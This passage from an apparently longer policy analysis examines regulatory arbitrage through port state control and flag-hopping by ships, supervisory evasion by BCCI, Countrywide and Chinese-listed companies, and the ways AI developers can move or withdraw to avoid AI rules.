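Members can't inspect every ship at every call, so they rank ships by risk. Since 2011 the ranking has used a ship's type and age, its deficiencies and detentions over the past 36 months, and the records of its flag, the company that runs it and its classification society. The owner usually chooses the classification society, a private body that surveys ships, often on behalf of the flag state. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months and low-risk ships only every two or three years, so a good record saves the owner time and money.

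Classification societies have very different detention records. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors blamed the Norwegian society DNV for faults behind 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections. For a group of small societies that the Paris MoU lists together as "other", there were 35 such detentions in 342 inspections.

The memorandum sorts flags into white, grey and black lists by comparing each flag's detentions over three years with an allowance of 7 per cent. A flag with few inspections could exceed 7 per cent by bad luck, so the formula adds a margin. With N inspections and p = 0.07, a flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

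Np + 0.5 + 1.645 √(Np(1 − p)).

Inspectors detained Tanzania's ships 59 times in 205 inspections. The limit was 21, which is 7 per cent of the inspections (about 14) plus the margin. To get on the white list, a flag must stay below 7 per cent by a similar margin.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
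| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | Grey |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Panama and Sierra Leone have almost the same detention rate, but Panama is on the white list and Sierra Leone on the grey list because Panama's much larger sample leaves less room for chance. The 7 per cent allowance is also well above the average detention rate, which was 4.18 per cent in 2025, so a flag can do clearly worse than average and still be on the white list.

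The lists gave large open registers a commercial reason to turn bad ships away. A register that accepts ships in any condition will end up on the black list, and then its better customers will face more inspections and may leave. Smaller registers can still make money from ships that other registers reject.

Owners can also try to improve a ship's ranking by changing its flag or classification society instead of repairing it. *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011) followed 7,500 ships over six years of inspections and found that ships in worse condition were more likely to change flag and classification society. This is consistent with owners trying to avoid inspectors, though a register or society may also have pushed some of these ships out. The ranking is partly protected against such moves because it includes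 the ship's own history, which stays with the ship under any flag.

### No more favourable treatment

Most safety rules at sea come from treaties, and a treaty normally binds only the states that have joined it. A flag state could therefore attract shipowners by staying out of a treaty such as the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which covers pay and living conditions. The main shipping treaties close this gap with a "no more favourable treatment" clause, which requires member states to hold every foreign ship in their ports to the treaty's standards, even if the ship's flag state never joined.

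A state can lawfully inspect foreign merchant ships in its ports because the ports are part of its territory and those ships have no general right to enter. It can set conditions for entry without the flag state's consent, much as some AI rules are a condition of access to a market. A ship whose flag state has not joined the treaty may face a closer inspection, because it has no treaty certificate and the inspector must establish that it meets an equivalent standard.

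In the autumn of 2024, members of the Paris MoU checked seafarers' wages and employment agreements on 3,863 ships. They detained 30 ships, or 0.78 per cent, for serious faults in these areas. The Paris MoU took this as a sign of good compliance. But inspectors see the contracts and pay records that the people running a ship choose to show them, so they probably miss some underpayment.

### What an owner still gains by changing flag

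For ships, the cost of leaving a flag (L in the opening section's formula) is low, and port inspection works by increasing reach (r). Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping an old ship up to standard costs its owner 8 and moving it to a lax register costs 1. Without port inspection, r is 0, so no rule that costs more than 1 binds, and the owner changes flag. If port inspectors will enforce the same rule with probability 0.9, the ceiling on what a binding rule can cost rises to 10, and changing flag no longer saves the owner money. At 0.8 the ceiling is only 5, and the owner still changes flag. When leaving is this cheap, inspection has to be fairly thorough to affect the owner's choice.

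The owner could also keep the ship away from Europe, but losing all its European freight would cost far more than a new registration. Other regions have copied the scheme, which leaves fewer places to go. There are nine regional agreements in all, and the United States runs its own inspections. Members of the Tokyo agreement, which covers Asia and the Pacific, carried out 35,546 inspections of 19,980 ships in 2025, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. Some regions are less strict than others, so a ship that would fail inspection in Hamburg may still be able to work elsewhere for years.

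### Whether inspection makes ships safer

Members of the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found deficiencies in 9,879 of them. They detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans, up from 15 the year before. The detention rate has risen from about 3 per cent in 2019 to 4.18 per cent. The Paris MoU could find no single kind of fault that explained the rise and warned that shipping standards may be declining.

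A detention rate is a poor measure of the fleet's condition because inspectors look for bad ships. Suppose that good ships are detained in 1 per cent of inspections and bad ones in 10 per cent. An authority that inspects 100 of each will detain 5.5 per cent of them. If it gets better at finding bad ships and inspects 50 good ones and 150 bad ones, the rate rises to 7.75 per cent, although no ship has got worse. A ship's flag also affects its chance of being inspected, and owners choose flags with inspections in mind. Fan, Luo and Yin warn in *Flag choice and Port State Control inspections* (2014) that studying either effect without the other can give biased results.

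Following the same ship from one inspection to the next avoids part of this problem. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, used Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and found that reported deficiencies fell by 63 per cent after an inspection, based on 874 repeated inspections. A drop this large is hard to explain without some repairs, but part of it would have happened anyway, because a ship that attracts an inspector's attention on an unusually bad day will tend to look better the next time. The worst ships may also have been scrapped or gone to other ports, and so never had a second Swedish inspection.

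Mejia and colleagues later examined 42,071 inspections around the Indian Ocean from 2002 to 2009, more than half of them in Australia, to see whether ships had the same kind of fault at consecutive inspections. A ship with a fault in its fire and safety equipment at one inspection was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one at the next, after allowing for the ship's age and type. The figures for living conditions and the ship's structure were nearly as high. The effect was much smaller for certificates and not statistically significant for management faults. Owners seem to correct paperwork more readily than structural faults. A ship can have fewer faults in total and still repeat the same kind, so these findings are compatible with the Swedish result.

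Part of the pattern may come from which equipment inspectors check most closely. Among ships with faults, a given fault was 9.4 percentage points more likely to concern fire and safety equipment in inspections in Australia than in the smaller countries that the study grouped together. Mejia and colleagues suggest that each country has its own priorities.

Port inspections are meant to prevent accidents, but accidents are much harder to study because they are rare and nobody records the ones that an inspection prevented. Knapp and Franses (2008) made the most careful attempt in *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections*, using 183,819 inspections of 25,836 ships, of which 3,956 had had an accident. They matched ships that had an accident with similar ships that had not, so that age, type or ownership would not explain the difference, and focused on inspections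 in the six months before an accident.

Inspections in South America, the Indian Ocean and Australia reduced the probability of an accident more than those in northern Europe, North America or the Caribbean. Knapp and Franses think that ships may have several inspections close together under different schemes, so that one more adds little. That would also help to explain why the time between inspections mostly made no significant difference. Detention mostly made no significant difference either, which raises doubts about whether the main sanction in port inspection reduces accidents, and they recommend reviewing how authorities release detained ships. But inspectors detain ships that are already in poor condition. If a detained ship later has the same accident risk as the ship it was matched with, repairs may have lowered its risk to that level. Matching ships by age and type can't rule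 this out.

Inspectors may also be choosing the wrong ships. Heij and Knapp (2019), in *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents*, found a very low correlation between a ship's probability of detention and its probability of a serious incident. Inspectors who target likely detentions may therefore miss many of the ships most likely to sink or catch fire. The Tokyo agreement's report cites a strong correlation between detention and accident rates as proof that inspection works. Both findings can be true, because detention and accident rates can fall together across a region over the years even if the detained ships are not the ones that have accidents. Heij and Knapp's result is the relevant one for deciding which ships to board. Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011), in *Ship inspection strategies*, had already studied more than 400,000 ship arrivals and found that authorities could improve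 safety considerably by giving accident risk more weight.

There is fairly good evidence that inspection gets faults repaired, but the evidence that it prevents accidents is weaker and differs by region. None of these studies include the repairs owners make before a ship's first visit because they expect an inspection, which could be the largest effect.

### Tankers that stay away

Port inspection depends on owners wanting to use the port. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a fleet of mostly old tankers has grown up to carry oil in defiance of Western sanctions, as older fleets did for Iran and Venezuela. These ships load in Russia and sail through the Baltic and the English Channel to buyers in Asia without calling at an EU port. The Paris MoU acknowledges that ships passing along the coast fall outside its regular system. The other members have suspended Russia, which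 has little reason to detain ships carrying its own exports.

The usual statistics don't show the problem because they leave out tankers that stay away. In 2025, oil tankers that called at ports in the Paris MoU region had a detention rate of 2.68 per cent, well below average.

By the start of 2026 the EU had barred almost 600 ships from its ports and from services such as insurance. The sanctions aim to reduce Russia's oil income, but they also weaken an incentive to keep ships safe. A tanker barred from European ports has no European trade left to lose, so the threat of detention or a ban there doesn't deter its owner. For that ship, L has fallen to roughly zero, and r has fallen with it.

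Many of these ships also no longer have a real flag. A ship flies a false flag if it claims to be on a register that has no record of it, sometimes using papers from a website falsely presented as acting for that country. No state is then responsible for the ship's safety. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a think tank in Helsinki, counted 113 tankers carrying Russian oil that had flown a false flag at some point in the first nine months of 2025. In September, 90 were flying one, about six times as many as in December 2024. In May 2026 the Paris MoU's governing committee discussed the growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates and started work on a response, according to Marine Link's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026).

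Registers that enforce their rules can add to the number of ships flying false flags. Panama removed ships under sanctions from its register and set age limits, and its fleet shrank by 1.9 per cent, Lloyd's List reported. Removal protects Panama's reputation and makes it harder for the ship to get insurance and enter ports. But Panama then has no authority over the ship, and the owner may invent a flag instead of finding a stricter one. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, is preparing guidelines on ship registration, partly to combat fraud. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) notes that they will not be mandatory.

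Coastal states have fewer powers than port states. They must generally let a foreign ship pass through their waters if it does nothing harmful, and being old and badly insured doesn't count as harm. They can do more about a ship flying a false flag, because the law of the sea allows a warship to board a vessel that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality. Lawyers disagree about what the boarding party may do beyond checking the ship's papers.

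In April 2025 Estonia stopped the tanker *Kiwala*, which had no valid flag. Inspectors listed 40 deficiencies and released the ship about two weeks later, once it was registered and the faults had been dealt with. This was ordinary port state control, except that a navy had to bring the ship in. In September French forces boarded the same tanker off Brittany. It was now called *Boracay*, and its claimed flag was Benin's. France charged its captain with refusing to obey orders and let the ship go within a week.

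Such operations can also be dangerous. When Estonia tried to stop another tanker, the *Jaguar*, in May 2025, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace and the tanker continued to a Russian port. In January 2026, 14 states around the Baltic and North Seas warned that they might treat ships that switch between flags as having none. That month France seized the tanker *Grinch* in the Mediterranean on suspicion of flying a false flag, and held it until February, when its owner paid several million euros. Penalties of that size could deter owners if boardings became frequent, but each boarding takes a naval operation, and such tankers pass through European waters every day.

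## Financial firms that divided, chose or shut out their supervisors

A shipowner can exchange a strict flag for a lenient one with some paperwork, and financial firms can similarly choose where to incorporate and which licence to hold. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) divided itself between Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, so no supervisor could see the whole bank. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its federal supervisor by changing its type of licence. Chinese companies listed in New York didn't have to change location or licence, because until 2022 their government kept American inspectors away from their auditors' files.

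### How BCCI kept its supervisors in the dark

The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded BCCI in 1972 as a single bank in Luxembourg. Within a few years he split it into two banks under a holding company. BCCI SA stayed in Luxembourg and had most of the branches in Europe and the Middle East, while BCCI Overseas, in the Cayman Islands, had most of those in poorer countries. Neither bank did much business where it was registered, and the group's managers worked in London for most of its life. By 1991 the group had about 380 offices in nearly 70 countries, according to *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992), a study from the Bank for International Settlements.

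The authorities in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands were each responsible for a bank whose loans, customers and managers were almost all abroad. Countries where it had branches could examine those branches but not the rest of the group.

Abedi also split the audits between two firms. For the bank's first 15 years, Price Waterhouse audited the Cayman bank and Ernst & Whinney the Luxembourg one, and neither firm had the right to audit everything. A subcommittee of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, which investigated the affair, called this division a significant means of hiding fraud.

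In a simple example with invented figures, the Luxembourg bank lends 100 to the Cayman bank, which lends it to a borrower who doesn't exist. The auditor in Luxembourg sees a claim of 100 on a sister bank whose auditor has approved its accounts. The auditor in the Cayman Islands sees a loan with a signed confirmation from the customer. Both sets of accounts look sound, although the 100 is gone. BCCI did invent loans, route money in circles through its affiliates and persuade major customers to sign false confirmations.

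Divided audits can't be the whole explanation, because Price Waterhouse's British firm took over the audit of the entire group in 1987 and still approved the group's accounts for the next three years. The firm says BCCI deceived it until the spring of 1990, but the subcommittee didn't accept this as a full defence. It found that Price Waterhouse had recorded very poor practices in many parts of BCCI year after year without telling any regulator, and that BCCI had lent money to two Price Waterhouse partnerships in the Caribbean while they were auditing it.

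### What the Bank of England could have done

BCCI's London branches needed permission from the Bank of England to take deposits. Lord Justice Bingham spent about a year investigating how the Bank had supervised BCCI, and reported in October 1992. MPs debated his findings at length two weeks later (Hansard, *HC Deb 06 November 1992 vol 213 cc523-94*).

A new British licensing law in 1979 allowed the Bank of England to accept a foreign authority's approval of a bank as sufficient, and the Bank gave BCCI the lower of two grades of licence. One MP quoted Bingham's view that if a group's structure prevented the Bank from finding out how it did business, the Bank was "not only entitled but obliged to refuse a licence". Bingham also found that nobody had concrete evidence of malpractice in 1979. Anthony Nelson, the government minister, emphasised this and added that BCCI was profitable at the time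 and that neither its auditors nor Luxembourg had complained.

Nelson's defence is weaker than it sounds, because a bank that nobody can inspect will seldom produce concrete evidence of malpractice. A supervisor who waits for such evidence before objecting to the bank's structure may wait a very long time. BCCI also had a lot to lose in London (L, in the terms of the opening section, was large), so the Bank could probably have made it accept a simpler structure as a condition of staying, but it never ordered this. Bingham thought the Bank had perhaps been too cautious about using its legal powers and hadn't pursued the truth as rigorously as BCCI's poor reputation in the market warranted.

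In the late 1980s supervisors from several countries began meeting as a "college" to share what they knew about BCCI. This brought more facts together but still left no one in charge. Terence Higgins, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that everyone now accepted there should have been a single lead regulator.

Price Waterhouse finally took its concerns to the Bank of England in early 1990. The Senate subcommittee found that the auditors, the Bank, BCCI and the government of Abu Dhabi then agreed to reorganise BCCI instead of telling the public. Abu Dhabi's ruling family and institutions owned most of BCCI's shares. Price Waterhouse approved the accounts that April, with one footnote about the losses, on the understanding that Abu Dhabi would cover them, and people went on depositing money in BCCI for more than a year.

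The delay had a respectable motive, since closing a bank hurts its depositors and a rescue might have spared them. Nelson argued that depositors lose whether a bank is closed early or late. BCCI had $16 billion on its books at the end, down from a peak of $23.5 billion, so he thought closing it earlier might even have hurt more people. But an earlier closure would not have hurt those who deposited money during the final year. Bingham said one could only speculate about what would have happened if the Bank had acted differently.

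On 24 June 1991 the Bank received a draft report from Price Waterhouse alleging serious and widespread fraud. On 5 July authorities in Luxembourg, London, the Cayman Islands, New York and California moved against BCCI, and Luxembourg asked every other country with a branch of BCCI SA to do the same. Once the supervisors acted together, BCCI could not escape them by moving elsewhere. Touche Ross, the accountancy firm that supplied most of the liquidators, estimated that creditors would recover less than ten cents on the dollar without outside money, or 30 to 40 cents with a contribution from the majority shareholders.

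### One supervisor for the whole group

Supervisors from the largest economies had already agreed on how to divide responsibility for international banks. The Basel Committee, their joint forum, drew up principles in 1975 and revised them in 1983, but only as recommendations. After BCCI, the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) turned some of these principles into four rules that its members would expect each other to follow:

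1. A home authority capable of consolidated supervision should oversee every international bank. It has to receive figures for the bank's worldwide business, check them for itself, and be able to block corporate structures that get in the way.
2. A bank needs consent from both its home authority and the host country's authority before it opens an office abroad.
3. The home authority must have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
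4. A host country that finds any of these conditions unmet can restrict the bank or keep it out.

The fourth rule provided the enforcement. The Committee had no power over Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands, but its members controlled entry to the markets where an international bank wants to do business. A bank with a weak home supervisor now risked losing access to those markets, much as a badly kept ship risks losing access to European ports. That gave banks a reason to choose a capable supervisor, and small financial centres a reason to improve their supervision if they wanted to keep their banks.

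The standards left host countries considerable freedom. They could admit a bank whose home authority was still "actively working" towards the standards, or one with no adequate home supervisor if they supervised its local offices themselves. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law article, argued that such gaps could let banks avoid regulation and that the new rules did not significantly improve on the old ones. It was published in the winter of 1992, too early to draw on any experience of the rules. The Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) later acknowledged several problems in applying the standards. Supervisors from offshore centres, which the 1992 rules had put under pressure, helped to write it, so these centres were by then working on how to follow the rules.

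BCCI had secretly acquired shares in an American bank, First American, and the Federal Reserve fined it $200 million for doing so. In December 1991, before the Basel standards were issued, Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. Until then, a foreign bank needed only one state's permission to open a branch. The act also required approval from the Federal Reserve, which may generally give it only if the bank's home authorities supervise its worldwide operations on a consolidated basis. GAO's *International Banking*, a review by Congress's audit office, considered whether the act could be a model for writing the Basel standards into national law. An American bank regulator can be taken to court for breaking the act, but ignoring a Basel standard brings only disapproval from fellow regulators.

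The preamble to an EC directive said that a bank's head office should be in the country where the bank was registered, but this did not bind banks or supervisors. Another passage in a preamble discouraged banks from choosing a country to evade stricter standards elsewhere. Bingham wanted to make both express legal requirements.

He got one of them when the European Parliament and Council (1995) adopted a directive requiring a bank's head office and registered office to be in the same member state. If that rule had applied in the 1980s, BCCI would have had to move its managers to Luxembourg or register its main bank in Britain, where the Bank of England would have been its home supervisor. The passage against evading stricter standards stayed in the preamble, including when the EU consolidated its banking directives in 2000 (EUR-Lex, 2000). Legislators probably found the head-office rule easier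 to write, since anyone can check where a head office is, but a bank can always give another reason for choosing a country.

The 1995 directive also requires authorities to refuse a bank a licence if its close links with other companies, or the non-EU laws governing those companies, would prevent effective supervision. A close link includes owning 20 per cent or more of another company's shares or votes. Auditors must promptly report facts that could seriously affect a bank's finances, a duty Price Waterhouse did not have in the 1980s. The handbook of the FCA, a British regulator, still lists the directive as the *Post-BCCI Directive*.

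These repairs mostly improve supervisors' information, the E in Aghion and Tirole's model. They let one authority see the whole bank, but it still has to act on what it learns. The Bank of England knew a good deal about BCCI in April 1990, but the bank stayed open for another 15 months.

### Countrywide's change of licence

A bank in the United States can choose among several kinds of licence, or "charter", each with its own supervisor. In the 2000s the OCC supervised national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervised their parent companies. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised both savings institutions, or "thrifts", which specialise in home loans, and their parent companies.

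Countrywide, one of the largest US mortgage lenders, announced in late 2006 that it would convert its national bank to a thrift. The company said it was better placed to grow with a single primary regulator, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*. The conversion took effect on 12 March 2007. Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said it "aligns the regulatory supervision of the company with our strategic objectives", as National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OKd* reported.

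Others thought that Countrywide wanted easier supervision. The magazine *Financial Week*, as cited by HousingWire, reported that the OTS demanded smaller capital reserves than Countrywide's previous supervisors. Those supervisors had also required the company to record a loss immediately when it eased the terms of an existing loan, a rule that mattered more as borrowers began to fall behind. Both explanations may be true, since having one supervisor instead of two does save work, and an agency that specialises in mortgages suits a mortgage lender.

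Countrywide almost collapsed within the year, and Bank of America agreed to buy it in January 2008. The change of supervisor can't have caused much of this, since Countrywide had made many of its worst loans before March 2007. But Countrywide had been able to choose a new supervisor at a dangerous time, and that supervisor stood to gain from the choice.

The OTS and the OCC both lived on fees from the institutions they supervised. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* (2009) argued that both agencies had come to see banks as customers and were reluctant to do anything that might drive one to another charter. The centre was campaigning for a new consumer protection agency, and an agency's reluctance is hard to prove from outside, but the incentive is clear. Suppose one large lender pays 10 of a supervisor's budget of 100. If the lender leaves over a strict order, the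 supervisor must cut its spending by a tenth, while the lender's next supervisor gets the money. Funding by fees therefore makes a firm's threat to leave more powerful, much as Delaware's dependence on company fees may affect how it treats companies.

The OTS and the OCC were both funded by fees, so fees alone don't explain why the OTS was the more lenient of the two, if it was. The OTS was smaller and depended on a narrower industry, so a single large thrift mattered more to it. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, used the OTS as its case study of regulatory failure.

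### Closing the exit after an order

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS. In July 2011 the OCC took over supervision of federal thrifts, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took over state-chartered thrifts, and the Federal Reserve took over their parent companies. A lender unhappy with the OCC could no longer switch to another federal agency by becoming a federal thrift, because the OCC now supervised those too. It could still apply for a state charter, however, and the OCC is still funded mainly by fees.

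Section 612 of the act bars a bank from switching between a national and a state charter while it is under a formal enforcement order, or an agreement with its supervisor about a significant problem. Federal thrifts face a similar limit. The bank may still convert if its new federal supervisor sends the old one a plan for dealing with the problem and the old supervisor doesn't object within 30 days. The new supervisor must then carry out the plan.

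The exception works rather well in terms of the formula. If the bank leaves, the same demands still apply, so r is close to 1 and the bank gains nothing on that problem by moving. If the new supervisor won't take over the demands, the bank must stay. Banks can still convert for ordinary business reasons, which a complete ban would have prevented.

However, the rule applies only to banks already under an order. A bad examination report doesn't trigger the ban by itself, and a bank whose managers expect trouble at the next examination can apply to leave before its supervisor issues an order. Countrywide was not publicly known to be under an enforcement order when it converted, so the rule would probably not have stopped it. A wider rule might cover any bank with a poor rating, but it would also keep some banks under a supervisor that had rated them unfairly.

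### Two examiners for the same bank

The effect of changing supervisors is difficult to measure because banks choose their charters. If banks under one supervisor fail more often, the supervisor may be lenient, or risky banks may have preferred it. State-chartered banks offer a way around this problem, because state examiners and federal ones from the FDIC or the Federal Reserve take turns conducting the regular examinations of many of these banks.

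In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used these turns as a natural experiment. Both kinds of examiner rate the bank on the same scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. The rating is called CAMELS, after the six things it covers: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Because a schedule fixed in advance decides whose turn it is, a bank's condition is about as likely to worsen before a state visit as before a federal one. If the two groups of examiners judge alike, they should therefore lower ratings about equally often across many banks and years.

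The study covered 1996 to 2010. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, it looked at state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better, which were examined every 12 or 18 months. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, said that the results also held when the weaker banks were included. State-chartered banks made up a large share of American banks by number. When the article appeared, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve together examined about 5,000 of them, while there were 1,333 national banks.

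Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by raising them more often. As a result, many banks' ratings rose and fell depending on who examined them. Banks also reported worse loans when a federal examiner was in charge, which suggests that federal examiners made them admit to bad loans they would otherwise have carried at full value.

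The federal examiners could have been too harsh, or the state examiners too soft. Agarwal and colleagues found that a bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later if state examiners had been more lenient with it than federal ones. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the state examiners were too soft. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the leniency came partly from concern for the local economy. A weakening economy could therefore both lead a state to go easy on its banks and cause more of them to fail.

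The other main cause was a shortage of staff and money. The study found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the theory that examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. The usual story about supervisors who compete for banks therefore needs some qualification, because a state examiner can be lenient without any bad motive, out of worry that a strict rating would make the only bank in town stop lending. The study did not cover the OTS, a federal agency, so the question remains open there.

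The result also shows that r depends on enforcement as well as the written rule. Suppose a bank can leave a strict supervisor for another that has the same rules but enforces them half as often. The written rules alone would make r equal to 1 and give the bank no reason to move, but the weaker enforcement lowers r to about 0.5. If changing charter costs the bank 2 in legal fees and lost time, the strict supervisor's orders bind only if they cost the bank no more than 4 (the figures are invented). There would be no limit if both supervisors were equally strict in enforcing the rules.

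Alternating state and federal examinations is a partial remedy, because a state bank can't choose to see only the lenient state examiner. But banks must plan around ratings that may change even when their business hasn't. A problem that the state examiner overlooks can also grow for a year or more before a federal examiner arrives.

### Chinese audit files that American inspectors couldn't open

By 2022, Alibaba, PetroChina and more than 200 other Chinese companies had sold shares to American investors, who rely on auditors to check the companies' accounts. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect those auditors. Its inspectors choose some past audits, read the working papers and question the staff. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must accept these inspections,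 wherever the firm has its offices.

China didn't allow this. Its authorities treated the working papers as a matter of national sovereignty and possible state secrets. An auditor facing conflicting demands from two governments will usually obey the one that can imprison its partners. The Senate's investigators had met a similar obstacle when investigating BCCI. Price Waterhouse's British firm refused their subpoena, citing British law.

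The PCAOB tried to negotiate with Chinese regulators, and in 2011 its chairman, James Doty, described a meeting with them as the start of "accelerated efforts" to find a solution, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Eleven years later its inspectors still did not have full access to the auditors of Chinese companies. Those companies kept listing in New York because, although the United States had the legal right to inspect their auditors, refusal carried no serious consequence. In 2020 the coffee chain Luckin, which had listed the year before, admitted inventing hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

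The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 attached consequences to blocked audit inspections. PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* describes the first step, in which the board determines whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting audit firms. If so, companies that use those firms must make certain disclosures in their annual reports. The act originally required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in their shares after three consecutive years of obstruction, but Congress shortened this to two years in December 2022.

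Congress can't command Chinese officials, so the law puts the loss on the companies, which could then plead with the Chinese government. For most of them the loss would have been large. A private internet company with billions of dollars' worth of shares in New York had strong reason to want its auditor's files opened.

### The inspections of 2022 and the companies that left

The PCAOB determined in December 2021 that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which started the three-year countdown. It signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities in August 2022. The Standard's *US audit inspection of Chinese companies in Hong Kong ends* reported that the inspectors then worked in Hong Kong for seven weeks. They chose to inspect KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. They saw complete working papers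 and took testimony from the staff involved, according to TMTPost.

On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had complete access and withdrew its findings of the year before, which reset the count of years toward a trading ban. It credited "the leverage Congress created", as quoted in Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. The board has an interest in praising a law that strengthened it, but the timing supports its claim. More than 15 years of requests had failed, and access came two years after the law. Beijing may also have had its own reasons to reassure foreign investors in 2022, when Chinese share prices had fallen steeply, but the threatened ban was one of those investors' worries.

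Some companies left anyway. Shortly before the agreement, five of the largest state-run ones announced that they would delist from the New York Stock Exchange, according to Intelligize's *U.S. and China Finally Have an Audit Agreement, or Do They?* They were PetroChina, the oil company Sinopec and its Shanghai petrochemical subsidiary, China Life Insurance, and the Aluminum Corporation of China. Two state-owned airlines, China Eastern and China Southern, followed in early 2023. The companies said that few of their shares traded in New York and that listing there was expensive.

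Those reasons are believable, since all seven also had shares in Hong Kong and Shanghai and lost little by leaving New York. But that had been true for years, and the timing suggests that they also left because American inspectors might read files on China's oil supply or its largest insurer, though no company has said so. A company had reason to accept inspection only if its New York listing was worth more to it than keeping its files closed. The law therefore removed companies such as PetroChina, whose files were probably the most sensitive, and kept those, such as internet companies, that needed American money.

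The PCAOB could tolerate this outcome because its task is to protect people who invest in American markets, and a company that has left those markets no longer raises money there. Departures are a bigger problem for supervisors who want to prevent an activity altogether, because the activity continues. The United States also had to be willing to lose all 200 companies if Beijing refused, at some cost to American shareholders and to the exchanges that earn fees from listings. The law made that willingness more believable by requiring the ban, so officials didn't have to decide on it each year under pressure from shareholders and exchanges.

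### Access since 2022

The PCAOB published its first reports on the inspections in May 2023, according to its *All International Updates*. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed. First inspections in a country often go badly, but this was a poor result, and investors had gone without the information for years. Access has also led to penalties. In November 2023 the board fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million. In July 2025 it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, over audit work for Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

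American officials have since become more suspicious. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that new members of the PCAOB would examine whether China was really giving "robust access". Roland (2026) reported suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*. No public evidence shows how China might be doing this, but the concern is reasonable, because a government could limit inspections without openly breaking the agreement by delaying the handover of papers or discouraging witnesses.

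In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the board. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of China's securities regulator and a deputy finance minister. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), the American side repeated that it would not lower its inspection standards in China and that the cooperation depended on continued full access. Inspections were therefore still going on four years after the agreement, but the visit is weak evidence of access at other times, because nobody was likely to withhold a file while the chairman was there and both governments were watching.

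The threat behind the agreement may weaken with time. Chinese companies have increasingly listed in Hong Kong as well as New York, and Alibaba upgraded its Hong Kong listing to a primary one in 2024. A Hong Kong listing gives investors another place to trade the shares, so the company would lose less if the United States banned trading in them. The law would then have less power over the private companies too, unless trading elsewhere couldn't make up for the loss of American investors.

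## AI rules and developers that can move or withdraw

A bank needs a licence in most countries where it takes deposits, but an AI developer can sell to customers in a country where it has no office or staff. Lawmakers in Brussels, California and New York have therefore based their AI rules mostly on what a developer does with a model, and less on where it is headquartered. Developers have still threatened to leave, and some have kept products out of Europe. Manus, a start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore and sold itself to Meta, but Beijing then forced Meta to give it up.

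### Four ways to leave

OpenAI's executives reportedly considered moving the company's headquarters out of California while the state was reviewing its restructuring. Such a move may change the company law and taxes that apply to a developer, but the developer must still follow the rules of the places where it sells. The AI laws discussed below therefore don't need a clause on keeping the headquarters in place, like the one in OpenAI's agreement with California.

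It can also withhold a product from one market. It then avoids the rules on products sold there and gives up the revenue.

A developer can also move its researchers, training runs or data centres. This avoids rules that depend on where it builds a model, such as employment law and building permits. The EU has tried to prevent this for copyright. Under the preamble to its AI Act, every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market should respect EU copyright rules, even if it trained the model in a country with looser ones. Port inspectors similarly apply a treaty's standards to ships from states that haven't joined it.

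Finally, the owners can sell the company to a foreign buyer. If the company's home government can't block the sale, it will have less influence over the people who make the decisions.

### What triggers each law

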